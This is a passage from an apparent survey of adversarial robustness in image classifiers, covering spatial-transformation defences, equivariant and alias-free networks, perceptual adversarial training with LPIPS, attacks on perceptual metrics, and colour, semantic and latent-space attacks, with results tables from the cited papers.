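On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely improved accuracy under attack, while worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Voting helps more when the network has trained on a wider range of rotations than the attacker can use, because the defender also rotates the image and may turn one the attacker rotated by 30° to 45°. With training rotations of up to 40°, worst-of-10 training and voting together reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

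This robustness depends on seemingly minor details, such as how the corners left empty by a transformation are filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained with random transformations and black corners had 59.9% grid accuracy when the attack also filled the corners with black, but only 40.6% when the attack used the same angles and shifts and filled them with a mirror image of the picture. Training on both kinds of filling gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones.

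### Penalizing changes in the output

All of these training methods teach the network to label each transformed image correctly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty if the network's output for the transformed image differs from its output for the original:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in G(x)} L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \max_{x'\in G(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

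Here G(x) is the set of allowed transformations of x, and f gives the network's label probabilities. The KL divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice the trainer approximates each maximum with worst-of-k or a single random draw. Grid accuracies for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Transformation used in training | No penalty | KL penalty |
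|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.3 | 73.2 |
| Worst of 10 | 71.2 | 77.5 |

Training with the penalty on a single random draw works better than worst-of-10 training without it, and takes much less computation. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose λ based on grid accuracy on the test images. The grid seems dense enough, since using one with 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

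Gradient search was useful in training despite being a poor attack. Training, unlike evaluation, doesn't require finding the worst transformation every time. With a related penalty on differences in logits, five gradient steps per image gave 77.8% grid accuracy, compared with 75.9% for worst-of-10.

Yang and colleagues also proved that spatial robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. They divide all images into separate sets, each containing the transformed versions of one image. If every image in a set has the same label distribution, knowing which version you are looking at doesn't help predict the label, so a classifier can give all versions the same answer without losing accuracy. L∞ balls overlap instead of forming separate sets, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

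The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the best invariant classifier. On SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers at varying angles, worst-of-10 training with the KL penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% and grid accuracy from 18.9% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, where objects are mostly upright, clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.4%.

### L∞ noise and rotations together

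*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) measured the trade-off between L∞ and spatial robustness. PGD attacks changed more of the network's predictions as the range of random rotations in training widened, and random rotations changed more of them as the L∞ training budget grew. Both effects appeared on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

A changed prediction does not always lower accuracy, however. These are their accuracies for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The rotations are random, up to 180° in either direction.

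| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations only | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| L∞ only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| L∞, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then L∞ | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| L∞ and rotations together | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| CuSP | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

L∞ training alone lowered accuracy on rotated images by only one point, and rotation training could barely reduce robustness at 8/255 because there was almost none to begin with. The trade-off is much clearer when one network is trained for both kinds of robustness. Training in two stages fails because the network loses the first kind while learning the second. Training on both at once lowers all three accuracies far below those of networks trained for only one kind.

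CuSP, the remedy Kamath and colleagues propose, makes the training task harder in steps. It rotates each image at random, attacks the rotated image with PGD, and trains on the result. Each time the learning rate drops, the rotation range (120°, 150°, 180°) and the L∞ budget (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) both increase. Compared with training on the full task from the start, CuSP raised accuracy by 3 points against L∞ noise, 8 on rotated images and 10 on clean ones.

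Since the network and the final task were the same, at least part of the robustness lost in joint training was due to the training procedure rather than a conflict between the two goals. The best CuSP network is still 8 points below the L∞ specialist and 21 below the rotation specialist. The rotations here are random, so the 63.0% figure is little guide to accuracy when an attacker searches for the worst angle.

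Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off, using a task much like the one in which Tramèr and Boneh found L∞ noise and spatial attacks nearly incompatible. Here the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and rotations move only the weak features, as if the strong one were the centre pixel. If S is a classifier's accuracy on rotated inputs and A is its accuracy under L∞ attack, then

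$$A \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,S$$

If p = 0.6 and S = 90%, A can be at most 40%. If p = 0.95 and S is still 90%, the limit is 95.3%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both S and A. The theorem therefore rules out joint robustness only when the strong feature is unreliable.

### Equivariant networks

Another option is to build the symmetry into the network. A layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Convolutions are already equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, and group-equivariant networks extend this to rotations by applying each filter in several orientations. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

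Equivariant networks have only a small advantage without suitable training. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, which is equivariant to 90° turns and reflections, on the usual CIFAR-10 grid. It scored 16.9%, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary ResNet-32. Equivariance to 90° turns does not guarantee robustness to a 20° turn. Training with random rotations raised G-ResNet44 to 71.6%. The ResNet-32 reached 58.3% with random rotations and shifts, and 73.2% with the KL penalty. Kamath and colleagues found the trade-off with L∞ robustness in equivariant networks too.

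*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that equivariance also helps against L∞ noise without adversarial training. Its fully equivariant CIFAR-10 network kept 65.0% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. That is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training, and AutoAttack results would make it more convincing by helping to rule out gradient masking. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best partly equivariant network averaged 13.6% accuracy under attack at that budget and 0.8% at 0.03.

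### Shifts in vision transformers

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that even convolutional networks can fail on one-pixel shifts. One cause is aliasing, which occurs during downsampling. For example, a layer that keeps every second value turns 0, 0, 1, 0 into 0, 1. If the input shifts one place to 0, 0, 0, 1, the layer returns 0, 0, and the 1 is lost. Vision transformers have a similar problem because they cut the image into fixed patches, and a shift changes the contents of every patch.

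*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) redesigns a transformer to reduce its sensitivity to image shifts. The redesigned model filters out fine detail before each downsampling step and computes attention weights from sums over the whole image, which don't change when the image shifts. Michaeli and Soudry tested all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction on ImageNet, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other. The worst shift reduced the original transformer's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, but the redesigned one's only from 81.8% to 81.3%. Training took 487 hours for the redesigned model and 69 for the original.

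Images don't wrap around when a real camera moves, so this near-invariance doesn't fully carry over. On more realistic shifts, the redesigned network was still the most robust of those Michaeli and Soudry tested. But Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a realistic one-pixel shift could fool models designed for wrap-around shifts 11% of the time.

Pretraining on huge image collections hasn't made models robust to small shifts either. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change how OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two widely used pretrained models, represent about 40% of test images. Their method cut the rate at which such a shift fooled leading models to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%.

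*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, which means labelling each part of an image. DINOv2's score, where 1 is perfect, barely changed under a wrap-around shift (0.762 to 0.760) but fell to 0.456 under a 90° rotation. A variant that encodes position differently did no better on the rotation, scoring 0.445. The test used a single large rotation, so it doesn't show how DINOv2 would do against a search over small ones.

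## Adversarial training with a learned measure of visual similarity

Most of the defences so far need a designer to choose the perturbation types in advance and set limits for each, such as a budget for noise, a range of angles for rotations or a maximum distance that pixels can move. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace these separate types with a single set of all changes too slight for people to notice. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), approximates this set using the activations of a neural network.

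### Measuring how different two images look

Let d*(x, z) be how different images x and z look to people. Ideally, the perturbation set for x would contain every image z with d*(x, z) ≤ ε*, where ε* is the distance at which people start to see a difference. This set would exclude visible changes that don't alter the label, such as a bright sticker in one corner.

Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS along with about 484,000 human judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. People were 73.9% consistent with one another. Distances based on three networks trained only to classify images agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared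 with 63.2% for L2 distance. The networks closed about a third to a half of the gap between L2 and human consistency.

Laidlaw and colleagues compute LPIPS in four steps:

1. Run both images through a classification network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with a vector of numbers at each one.
2. Rescale each vector to length 1.
3. Divide the vectors in each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that layers with more positions don't dominate.
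4. Join all the vectors for an image x into one long vector φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance:

$$d(x, z) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(z) \rVert_2$$

Suppose the vector at one position is (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. After rescaling, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If nothing else changes and the layer has 2 × 2 positions, the distance is 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would not affect the distance, because only the vector's direction matters.

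Zhang and colleagues use the squared distance and add weights learned from the human judgements, so a value of 0.5 means different things in the two versions.

For most tests, Laidlaw and colleagues measured LPIPS with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and set the budget at 0.5. The five AlexNet layers they used have no negative outputs, so the largest possible distance is √10, or about 3.2. If a change affected every position in every layer equally, the activation vector at each position could rotate by up to about 13° within a budget of 0.5.

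### Why one LPIPS budget covers several perturbation types

Warping a sharp edge by 0.3 pixels takes an L∞ budget of about 0.3. That is more than the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels, so any L∞ budget large enough to allow such warps also allows changes that alter the label.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran L∞, L2, JPEG-space, StAdv and recolouring attacks on ImageNet-100 and measured how far each attack moved the images. The Lp distances varied widely between attack types, while the LPIPS distances were similar for changes that were about equally visible. A likely reason is that each activation that LPIPS compares responds to a pattern within a patch of the image, and an edge that moves slightly usually stays within the patch.

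This doesn't extend to every change that preserves the label. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that LPIPS distance increases under a 30° rotation and increases strongly under impulsive noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. People can easily see a 30° rotation, so it lies outside the ideal set too. PAT doesn't aim to cover the larger rotations in the previous section.

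### Attacks within an LPIPS budget

An attacker in this threat model, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the neural perceptual threat model, looks for the image z that maximizes the margin

$$M(z) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon$$

where z_i is the classifier's logit for class i and y is the true label. The classifier makes an error when the margin is positive. The search is harder than for Lp noise because the allowed set has no simple shape.

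Perceptual PGD (PPGD) takes the step that raises the margin most for a given LPIPS length η. Near the current image, a small change δ moves the activations by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. If g is the gradient of the margin, the best step is

$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\lVert J(J^\top J)^{-1} g\rVert_2}$$

For an image with two values, a gradient of (4, 2), and a J with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ordinary L2 PGD would step in the direction (4, 2), mostly changing the first value. PPGD steps in the direction (1, 2), because changing the first value increases the LPIPS distance twice as much as changing the second by the same amount. For real images, JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of JᵀJ with a vector. If a step leaves the allowed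 set, PPGD approximately projects the image back onto it.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{z}\; M(z) - \lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,z)-\varepsilon\big)$$

LPA runs five rounds of gradient steps, starting with λ = 0.01, and multiplies λ by ten after any round that leaves the image outside the budget. With a budget of 0.5, an image at distance 0.7 has a penalty of 0.002 at first and 20 when λ reaches 100. A final projection moves any image still outside the budget back within it.

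### Perceptual adversarial training

PAT uses the usual training objective with the LPIPS set in place of an Lp ball. LPA is too slow to run on every training batch, so training uses Fast-LPA, which runs a single round, raises λ from 1 to 10 during it, and skips the projection. When the classifier also measures the distance, ten steps of Fast-LPA take 21 forward passes and 11 backward passes, while PGD takes ten of each.

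Skipping the projection lets some training images exceed the stated budget. On CIFAR-10, one version of PAT trained without the projection at a budget of 0.5 had a union accuracy of 21.9%. Adding the projection cut this to 5.8%, about the same as training without it at a budget of 0.4 (4.9%).

The two main versions of PAT use different networks to compute LPIPS. Externally bounded PAT uses a separate network trained beforehand, here AlexNet. Self-bounded PAT uses the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training. In principle, the classifier could become more sensitive to small changes, which would shrink the allowed set and make the task easier. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even LPIPS from an untrained network matches human judgements better than L2 distance does, which suggests that the distance is meaningful even early in training.

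### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice in adversarial images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw an ImageNet-100 photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

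The table gives the percentage of answers that were "different" and how often each attack fooled a network trained against it. The medium budgets include 4/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for PPGD and LPA.

| Attack | Noticed, medium budget | Noticed, large budget | Attack success, medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 11 | 39 | 44.3 |
| L2 | 12 | 51 | 59.0 |
| JPEG | 16 | 51 | 25.2 |
| StAdv | 17 | 37 | 34.7 |
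| Recolouring | 42 | 75 | 30.8 |
| PPGD | 9 | 25 | 68.6 |
| LPA | 27 | 45 | 98.4 |

Across attacks and budgets, the average AlexNet LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. These are averages over many images, so the correlation doesn't show that LPIPS predicts which individual changes people will notice. People could also see many of the changes. They noticed medium recolouring about ten times as often as they reported a difference between identical images.

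### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them at the medium budgets. The rows named after an attack show results for networks trained only on that attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
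| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| StAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

Training on warps or recolouring alone gives almost no protection against other attacks. L2 training is the best of the single-attack methods, and its closest match is AlexNet-bounded PAT. The two have nearly the same accuracy on clean images and under L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, but PAT scores 16 points higher against warps and ten points higher against recolouring.

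The CIFAR-10 tests used budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2. The "max" row is for max training on all four attacks in the table.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Max | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
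| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

AlexNet-bounded PAT has the best union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12 points below max training's. Self-bounded PAT has similar clean accuracy to max training and almost the same union accuracy, without using any of the four attacks. PAT also took about a quarter as long to train as max training.

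Self-bounded PAT can also trade clean accuracy for union accuracy, much as the AlexNet version does. By default, PAT attacks only the training images that the network already classifies correctly. Attacking every training image raised the self-bounded network's union accuracy to 26.8% and lowered its clean accuracy to 74.5%.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT nearly doubled mean accuracy on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, from 26% to 49%. The averaging error described earlier affects the 26% figure. AlexNet-bounded PAT averages 53.6% on L∞, StAdv and recolouring attacks, compared with 33.6% for the L2-trained network. Neither network trained on these attacks. The gain is still large, and nearly all of it comes from StAdv.

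PAT beats the networks trained specifically on StAdv and recolouring, probably because of the size of the training budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the budget for the StAdv-trained network, its StAdv accuracy rose from 53.9% to 76.1%, well above PAT's, but its union accuracy was still only 0.2%. PAT also did better than Lp training on common corruptions such as blur.

### How unseen the test attacks were

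Most of PAT's success wouldn't count as generalization to unseen attacks under Dai and colleagues' strict standard, because its perturbation set already contains many of the perturbations that the test attacks produce. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) uses a looser standard and lists PAT as a defence with partial knowledge of the attacker, since PAT didn't train on the test attacks themselves.

It is less clear how much the sets overlap. On ImageNet-100, nearly every image vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks was also vulnerable to LPA, but two attacks may succeed on the same image by changing it in quite different ways.

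Distances on CIFAR-10 suggest that many test attacks lay outside PAT's stated budget. The attacks' average LPIPS distance, measured with AlexNet, was 1.13, while the training budget was 1.0. For the self-bounded version of PAT, the average was 0.88 and the budget was 0.5. The sets of perturbations used in training were somewhat larger than these budgets, because Fast-LPA skips the projection.

PAT therefore seems to generalize somewhat beyond its budget, but that budget must still be large. Cutting the AlexNet budget from 1.0 to 0.7 lowered StAdv accuracy from 64.5% to 33.2% and union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%, while clean accuracy rose to 80.0%.

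### Accuracy under LPIPS attacks

PAT does much worse against LPA, the strongest attack on its own threat model. At an AlexNet budget of 0.5, the best PAT network gets 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100, while the other adversarially trained networks get at most 1.1% and 0.5%. People noticed LPA's changes 27% of the time at this budget, so some of the images are visibly altered, but PAT is still far from robust to all imperceptible changes. Adding the variation penalty of Dai and colleagues raised accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21 points.

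The result depends heavily on which network measures the distance. On ImageNet-100, a PAT network kept at least 39.6% accuracy under LPA when the network itself measured the distance, with a budget of 0.25. It kept only 2.4% when AlexNet measured the distance, with a budget of 0.5. The budgets are roughly equivalent because AlexNet distances are about twice as large.

An attacker usually has to change a classifier's activations to fool it. In a self-bounded attack, those same activations measure the distance, so the changes count toward the attack's limit. When AlexNet measures the distance instead, the attacker can look for image changes that affect the classifier much more than they affect AlexNet. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance therefore depends on the network that measures it, and robustness within one network's set may not carry over to another's.

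### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS comes from a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L∞ changes of at most 0.05 that maximized the LPIPS distance. The distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. Errors like this can put changes that people barely notice outside PAT's allowed set, so PAT doesn't train on them.

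It is uncertain how visible these changes were. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe them as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is 12.75/255, and people in the earlier study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks of size 8/255. The attack's goal matters as well as its size. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, L∞ changes of 16/255 had an average LPIPS distance of only 0.24. *RAID* also cautions that people may be able to see a change even when its LPIPS value is low.

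Ghazanfari and colleagues made the metric more robust by training it adversarially. They attacked one of the two distorted patches that people had compared and trained the metric, R-LPIPS, to still match the human judgments. On patches distorted by neural networks, an L∞ attack of 8/255 lowered agreement with those judgments from 83.5% to 68.4% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS.

They then ran LPA with R-LPIPS as the distance and a budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.0% for self-bounded PAT and 0.2% for AlexNet-bounded PAT. But 0.5 is probably a much looser limit in R-LPIPS than in LPIPS. On ImageNet-100, even L∞ changes of 0.05 chosen to maximize R-LPIPS stayed far below 0.5, so the budget seems to allow all such changes and larger ones. A fair comparison would need budgets at which people notice the changes equally often.

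### Certified and adversarially trained metrics

Newer metrics match human judgement better but can be just as fragile. DreamSim combines features from three vision transformers, and its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset of human choices about which of two images is more like a third. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) found that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of these choices. Changing the reference image by an L2 distance of 0.5 cut agreement to 46.3%, and a distance of 2 cut it to 0.9%.

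Their own metric, LipSim, comes with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, using layers that ensure an L2 change of length r moves the network's features by at most r. The distance to any other image then also changes by at most r. For a choice between images x₀ and x₁, no change to the reference image shorter than

$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)|}{\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert_2}$$

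can reverse the choice, where f gives the features. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.2 and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, then R = 0.2.

LipSim's guarantee covers fewer choices as the allowed change to the image grows. One version agreed with people on 82.9% of choices without an attack. It was provably correct on 66.4% of choices for L2 changes up to 0.14, and on 23.5% for changes up to 0.42.

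Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, got much higher accuracy under attack, though without a guarantee. They started with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned its image network on L∞ attacks of 4/255. They computed the distance between two images from the angle between their feature vectors. The table shows how well the resulting metric agrees with people on NIGHTS when the attacker alters the reference image.

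| Metric | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LipSim, tuned for robustness | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it raised agreement with people on clean images by five points. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean little to people. The robustness also transferred well from L∞ attacks to L2 attacks, which the training didn't include.

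It transferred less well to the image patches that Zhang and colleagues collected, where the tuned version's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under L∞ attacks and to 20.0% under L2 attacks, both worse than random guessing. These tests also don't show whether the metric would resist warps or recolouring. Croce and colleagues applied it to image search and filtering, so their results don't establish how well it would work as the distance in PAT.

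### Alternatives and current use

Another option, which avoids a neural distance, is to measure how far a change moves an image towards other classes. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) do this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* with a measure they call Projected Displacement. They estimate the relevant directions from training images with different labels.

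Suppose moving an image ten units in one of these directions would change its true label. A perturbation that moves it five units in that direction has a threat of 0.5, and the perturbation's overall threat is the largest such value over all directions. Blur or noise can then have a large L∞ size but a low threat. The weakness is that a perturbation at right angles to every estimated direction has zero threat, even if it makes the image unrecognizable.

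LPIPS is still commonly used. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) uses it to measure how much a defence disrupts fake images. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether LPIPS, DreamSim and DISTS score two crops of a real texture as closer to each other than a real crop is to a generated one. DreamSim did so most consistently, but the test didn't include adversarial changes, to which DreamSim is highly vulnerable.

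## Colour, semantic and combined attacks

Perceptual adversarial training covers changes that people can hardly see. Many obvious changes also don't change the correct label, since a blue car repainted red is still a car. Attackers can make such changes by recolouring an image, editing it with a generative model, or chaining several kinds of change.

### Recolouring with a single function

ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) treats each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional colour space. It lays a grid over that space and chooses a new colour for each grid point. A colour between grid points shifts by a weighted average of the shifts of the eight surrounding points. The attack constrains only the grid points, and uses PGD to find a recolouring that causes an error.

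Distances in red-green-blue (RGB) space poorly reflect how different two colours look, so Laidlaw and Feizi also used CIELUV, a space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different. On CIFAR-10, the CIELUV attack cut an undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%, and the RGB version cut it to 5.9%. Converting images to greyscale first left only 4.1% accuracy, because the attack can still change each colour's brightness.

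They also trained networks on different attacks and tested each one on the attacks it wasn't trained on. The TRADES row is for a network trained with TRADES, a variant of L∞ adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | L∞, 8/255 | StAdv warps | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |
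| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

L∞ training protected against recolouring better than training on recolouring did. A likely reason is that ReColorAdv keeps every colour fairly close to the original, so its changes resemble L∞ noise.

Combining attacks also produces images that no single attack can. For example, suppose an attacker may darken a whole image by up to 10% and then add L∞ noise of up to 0.03. If two grey pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.8, darkening can reduce them to 0.45 and 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.48. Noise alone couldn't do this because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, and darkening alone couldn't because the two pixels have changed by different proportions. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combined attack can produce such images from any image that isn't too dark, as long as the brightness limit is larger than the noise limit.

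Training on recolouring, noise and warps combined gave only 3.6% accuracy against the combination, perhaps partly because the attacks used in training were weak. A network trained on recolouring and noise together scored 2.7% under warps alone but 4.6% under all three attacks combined, even though the combined attack could have used the same warps and nothing else. The search for adversarial images therefore missed some in testing, and training used only a third as many search steps as testing.

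### Attribute edits and unrestricted adversarial examples

Generative models let attackers make edits that a person would describe in words. *SemanticAdv* (2019) changes one attribute of an image at a time. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) edits photographs of faces to fool a gender classifier, using generators that take a list of attributes as input. The attacks grew stronger as the attacker controlled more attributes, and adding eyebrows to the list lowered the classifier's accuracy by nearly 30%.

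Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the requirement that an adversarial example be a modified version of an original image. In their unrestricted threat model, an adversarial example is any realistic image that the classifier labels differently than people would. This includes every ordinary adversarial example as well as images created from scratch.

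To find new ones, they trained a generator g that turns a list of m random numbers z and a class y into an image. They then searched for the z that minimizes

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong class t. The second keeps z near a random starting point z⁰, so that different searches give different images. The third rewards images that a separate classifier, c, still assigns to class y. Five people then labelled each image, and the majority decided its true class.

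Song and colleagues tested an untargeted version of this attack on an MNIST network that had been proven to misclassify at most 5.8% of existing digits under noise of up to 0.1. They generated 10,000 digits that the network misclassified, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing digits. The 88.8% also can't be compared with the 5.8%, because it is a share of generated digits that the network had already misclassified.

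*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on the same idea. A model would label images as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers with full access to the model could submit any image. An attacker would win if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. To prevent models from always abstaining, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a set of clean images correctly. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money. Such a contest can show that a defence fails, but whether a defence survives depends partly on how hard people try to break it.

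### Training in a generator's latent space

Labelling every training image by hand would be far too slow. A generator can avoid this work, because a small change to its input, called the latent code, usually produces a realistic image of the same thing.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, combined attacks on the latent code with ordinary L∞ attacks. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph they found the latent code w whose image g(w) matched it best, then trained the classifier on these generated versions. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), minimizes the sum of two worst-case losses:

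$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i)+\delta,\, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i+\lambda),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here δ changes pixels by up to ε = 4/255, and λ changes the latent code by up to η = 0.02. The "Latent" column shows accuracy under attacks on the latent code. DMAT didn't train on any of the attacks in the columns to the right of "Latent".

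| Training | Clean | L∞ | Latent | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 42.0 | 21.2 |
| Latent only | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 14.7 |
| DMAT | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 51.6 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 29.7 |

DMAT did better than L∞ training on all seven unseen attacks. Its clean accuracy was also 4.7 points higher, which could account for much of the gain on snow, elastic warps and JPEG. The gains on fog, L2 and L1 were about twice as large.

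The benefit carried over to the original photographs, which StyleGAN can't reproduce exactly. There, DMAT's average gain on the six unseen attacks other than L1 was 6.2 points, the same as on the generated versions. (The L1 figures for the adversarially trained networks are identical in the two sets of results, which suggests a copying error.)

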